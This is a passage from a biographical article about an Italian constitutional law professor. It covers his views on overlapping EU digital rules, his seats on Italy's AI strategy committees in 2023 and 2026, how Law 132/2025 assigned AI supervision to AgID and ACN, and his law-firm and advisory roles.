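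Meyers and de Streel share much of Raffiotta's diagnosis, and he cites Meyers's earlier criticism of the AI Act. But they are more wary of the companies that call for deregulation. Large incumbents may invoke competitiveness to attack rules that help newcomers enter the market, so they advise particular scepticism about calls to remove a rule that smaller and younger firms want to keep. Raffiotta's list of overlapping laws includes the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms and may help the small firms he worries about. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave support or input to the CERRE project, which makes the warning about incumbents more notable.

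The Commission has moved some way towards Raffiotta's position. In February 2025 it withdrew a proposed regulation on privacy in electronic communications after eight years of discussion. In June the Council and Parliament agreed on faster procedures for cross-border GDPR cases. Raffiotta wrote that Brussels had rejected calls to "stop the clock" on the AI Act, but the Commission had changed its position by the time his article came out.

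On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply in August 2026, until December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the latest date would be August 2028. The same package, the Digital Omnibus, also proposed changes to the GDPR and the cookie rules, and a single entry point for reporting an incident under several laws. The Commission has also decided to carry out a "Digital Fitness Check" of the EU's digital rules as a whole.

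A delay would give companies more time to prepare but leave the overlaps in place. The single entry point would do more to address the problem in Raffiotta's data-breach example, because an organisation could report an attack once without losing the protection each law provides.

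## Advisory roles for the Italian government, 2023 to 2026

Raffiotta stopped advising the Garante in October 2023 to join a group of experts who were to write Italy's AI strategy. Italy's existing AI programme, for 2022–2024, predated ChatGPT, and in July 2023 an interministerial committee decided to revise it. A prime ministerial decree then created the Coordination Committee to help Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation.

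The decree appointing Raffiotta is dated 13 October, according to a later act of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, the prime minister's office. *Biografie dei relatori* (2025), a set of speakers' profiles for an event in Milan, wrongly dates the appointment to 6 October.

### The first committee and its strategy

AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a press release from the government's digital agency, lists the thirteen experts who made up the committee when Butti presented it to the press on 9 November 2023. Most were academics, including the coordinator, Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria and president of the Italian AI association. Other members included Paolo Benanti, who advised Pope Francis on AI, and Maria Chiara Carrozza, president of the National Research Council. Raffiotta was the only professor of constitutional law.

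The government expected a strategy in early 2024, but the full text came out on 22 July. By then the committee had a fourteenth member, Antonio Teti. In AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), Butti said the text was already helping the government prepare a national AI law. The Senate had just begun hearings on the bill that became Law 132/2025.

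The committee's text, AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), starts from the gap between Italian research and business. Italy ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, with 3,261, but only 15% of its small and medium-sized firms started an AI pilot project that year. It also had the EU's lowest share of graduates in information and communication technology, at 1.5%.

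The committee proposed 24 actions in research, public administration, business and education. Researchers would build Italian generative models, public bodies would get guidelines on buying and developing AI, small firms would get help adopting it, and workers would retrain. The committee worried that a country that only imported AI would depend on foreign suppliers and absorb the values built into their systems.

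Three further actions would support the rest by creating a national register of datasets and models, improving digital networks and setting up an AI foundation. The foundation had the largest role. It would run a fund, carry out the strategy and publish a yearly assessment, and the committee suggested placing it directly under the prime minister's office. Each of the 24 actions had a numerical target, but the committee chose to measure only whether the actions met their targets and left out their costs, so the monitoring could not show whether the money was well spent.

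AgID (2025) explained in a webinar that the three-year plan for public-sector IT turns the strategy's goals for public administration into operational steps.

Two passages resemble Raffiotta's own work. The committee lists "national over-regulation" among six risks to the strategy, names many of the EU laws that he criticises, and advises Italy to support the AI Act with guidelines instead of adding more rules. In the last chapter, on regulators, it uses the English words "over regulation" to describe the overlap among digital laws and among the authorities that enforce them.

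Raffiotta had used the same term for the same problem in 2023, so he could plausibly have written both passages. But the chapters are unsigned, and a technical secretariat at AgID helped the committee draft its documents. The committee of fourteen also had to accept the wording.

### What Law 132/2025 changed

Law 132/2025, of 23 September 2025, made the national AI strategy a legal requirement. Under Article 19, the Department for Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, prepares and updates the strategy. The department needs the agreement of the national AI authorities and must consult three ministers: the business minister on industrial policy, the universities minister on education and research, and the defence minister on systems with civilian and military uses. The interministerial committee for the digital transition (CITD) then approves the strategy at least every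 two years. The department monitors the results with AgID's help and sends them to Parliament every year.

The same article creates another "coordination committee" to steer the public bodies and foundations that work on AI. Its members are ministers or their delegates, and it is separate from the group of experts to which Raffiotta belongs.

Article 20 names two national AI authorities. AgID promotes innovation and supervises the organisations that certify AI systems. The national cybersecurity agency, ACN, checks that AI systems comply with the law, and can inspect them and impose penalties. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for financial markets and insurance keep supervisory roles in their own sectors.

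The committee had recommended that one agency do both jobs, as a single point of contact that could guide companies through the overlapping rules. It wanted that agency to work closely with ACN but remain independent of it, because the two would apply different bodies of law and need different expertise. Parliament instead divided the work and gave the supervision to ACN itself. The law also gives the department the monitoring role that the committee had intended for its foundation.

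The law is closer to the committee's advice on national over-regulation. Article 16 lets the government legislate on the data and algorithms used to train AI, but not add to the AI Act's obligations in areas the Act covers. The committee may have influenced this limit, though others also wanted it. The Democratic Party's group in the Chamber of Deputies, Deputati PD, welcomed the approval of its own amendment against obligations beyond the European ones.

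The same deputies objected to Article 20, arguing that a government agency should not oversee AI, whichever party is in power, and called for a single independent authority. Speziale (2026), in *Le autorità nazionali per l'intelligenza artificiale*, also questions the choice of AgID and ACN. The AI Act requires national authorities to be independent, impartial and free from bias, and Speziale compares the Italian and French arrangements to ask whether Italy's can supervise high-risk systems independently.

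The government's choice was faster, because both agencies already existed and worked on digital matters, whereas Italy would have had to build a new authority while the AI Act was coming into force. But speed does not answer the objection about independence. The committee's plan would have only partly satisfied the critics. The committee proposed a single body, but still called it an agency and insisted on its independence from ACN rather than from the government.

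The powers of the two authorities were still under discussion in 2026. On 10 June, the cabinet gave preliminary approval to a draft decree on them. In its cover letter, the government asked Parliament to examine the draft urgently, even though it did not yet have the opinions of the Garante, ACN or AgID (Governo italiano, 2026).

Raffiotta does not appear to have commented publicly on the strategy, or on Law 132/2025 as a whole. But in February 2026 he complained that there were too many digital authorities, a criticism that extends to Italy's two. His published view on this point is closer to the committee's recommendation than to the law.

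### The committee of May 2026

On 10 February 2026 Butti told the prime minister that the strategy needed updating and asked for the names of experts. He then wrote to the three ministries that Article 19 requires the department to consult. The defence ministry replied last, on 5 May, and the decree creating the new committee followed the next day. Butti signed it on the prime minister's behalf.

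The new committee again has thirteen members, with Greco as coordinator. Only five belonged to the first one: Greco, Benanti, Raffiotta, the communication expert Marco Camisani Calzolari and Giuliano Noci of the Politecnico di Milano. The three ministries and the legal department of the prime minister's office each have a representative. The committee therefore has closer links to the government than its predecessor, which consisted mainly of academics. It also has more legal expertise, with Emilio Tosi as a second law professor from Milano-Bicocca.

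No member represents companies, trade unions or consumers. The committee can hold hearings with businesses, local authorities and trade unions, and can ask public and private organisations for studies, provided they work for free.

The decree sets these terms:

- The committee works under Butti's direct authority.
- Members receive no pay, attendance fees or expenses.
- They must sign a confidentiality agreement and may not use or disclose what the committee discusses or the results of its studies.
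- The committee ends by 31 January 2027 at the latest, but the undersecretary can reactivate it and give it new topics and deadlines.

Raffiotta's biography at the University of Milano-Bicocca describes the thirteen as experts "tasked with drafting" the next strategy. That wording fits the first committee better than the second. Under the 2026 decree, the experts support Butti in updating the strategy, while Law 132/2025 makes the department responsible for preparing it. A technical secretariat writes a summary of each meeting for the politicians in charge. It includes officials from the department, AgID and ACN, so the authorities that must agree to the strategy take part from the start.

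CITD makes the final decision. Butti may have a strong influence there too, since he chaired its meeting on 26 November 2025 (Comitato interministeriale per la transizione digitale, 2025). Raffiotta can make proposals at the committee's meetings, but he has no vote on the strategy.

His two appointments show that the government values his advice, but not how much of it the government follows. Readers can compare the first strategy with his earlier articles and with the law that Parliament passed. They will be able to do the same with the next one, but the confidentiality rules prevent members from explaining who proposed what. A sentence against over-regulation could come from Raffiotta, another member or the business ministry, and Butti may have wanted it anyway.

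The committee began work on 18 June 2026. Butti said in a news agency report from that day, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo*, that the new strategy should turn the opportunities offered by Law 132/2025 and the AI Act into development, trust and responsible innovation. In early December 2026 there was no sign of an approved strategy for 2026–2028, and the committee's deadline was less than two months away.

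By then, more than two years had passed since the previous strategy was published. It is less clear whether the government has missed the two-year limit, because the requirement dates only from September 2025 and Article 19 does not specify when the first period begins.

### Other public appointments

Raffiotta holds three other public posts. On 5 July 2024, as the first strategy neared publication, he joined a scientific committee at the Department of Public Administration. The committee directs and supervises AI training for public employees through Syllabus, the government's online training project. This work is closely related to the strategy, which called for retraining in both public administration and companies. According to ADVANT Nctm, he has also taught law in the National School of Administration's AI courses since 2024.

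Milan's city council elected Raffiotta to the city's Board of Guarantors by a two-thirds majority in October 2023, the same month he joined the Coordination Committee. Since February 2026 he has also been legal adviser to the parliamentary intergroup on the space economy, an informal group of members of parliament from different parties who share an interest in the subject.

### Law firms, Datrix and AIRIA

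Raffiotta has also worked in the private sector throughout his time on the two committees. LCA Studio Legale announced him as of counsel on 13 December 2022, ten months before his first appointment, and he was still there in January 2025. He later moved to ADVANT Nctm, also as of counsel. The firm's profile of him, which mentions the decree of 6 May 2026, gives no starting date. He works there on digital regulation and public law, and supports space-economy projects on regulatory matters.

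*Biografie dei relatori* records that in January 2025 he was also an independent director of Datrix, a listed company that develops AI systems. The post is missing from the profiles that his university and ADVANT Nctm published after May 2026. It may have ended, though short biographies often leave out directorships.

He is a founding member of AIRIA, an Italian association for the regulation of AI, and coordinates its scientific committee. He also advises the Politecnico di Milano's research observatories on AI and robotics.

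The 2026 decree allows the government to change the committee's membership if any of the thirteen members has a potential conflict of interest. It does not forbid members to work for companies or law firms, and most of them need another job because the committee's work is unpaid. The decree also does not require members to publish a list of their outside interests, but Raffiotta's own biographies have made most of his outside roles public.
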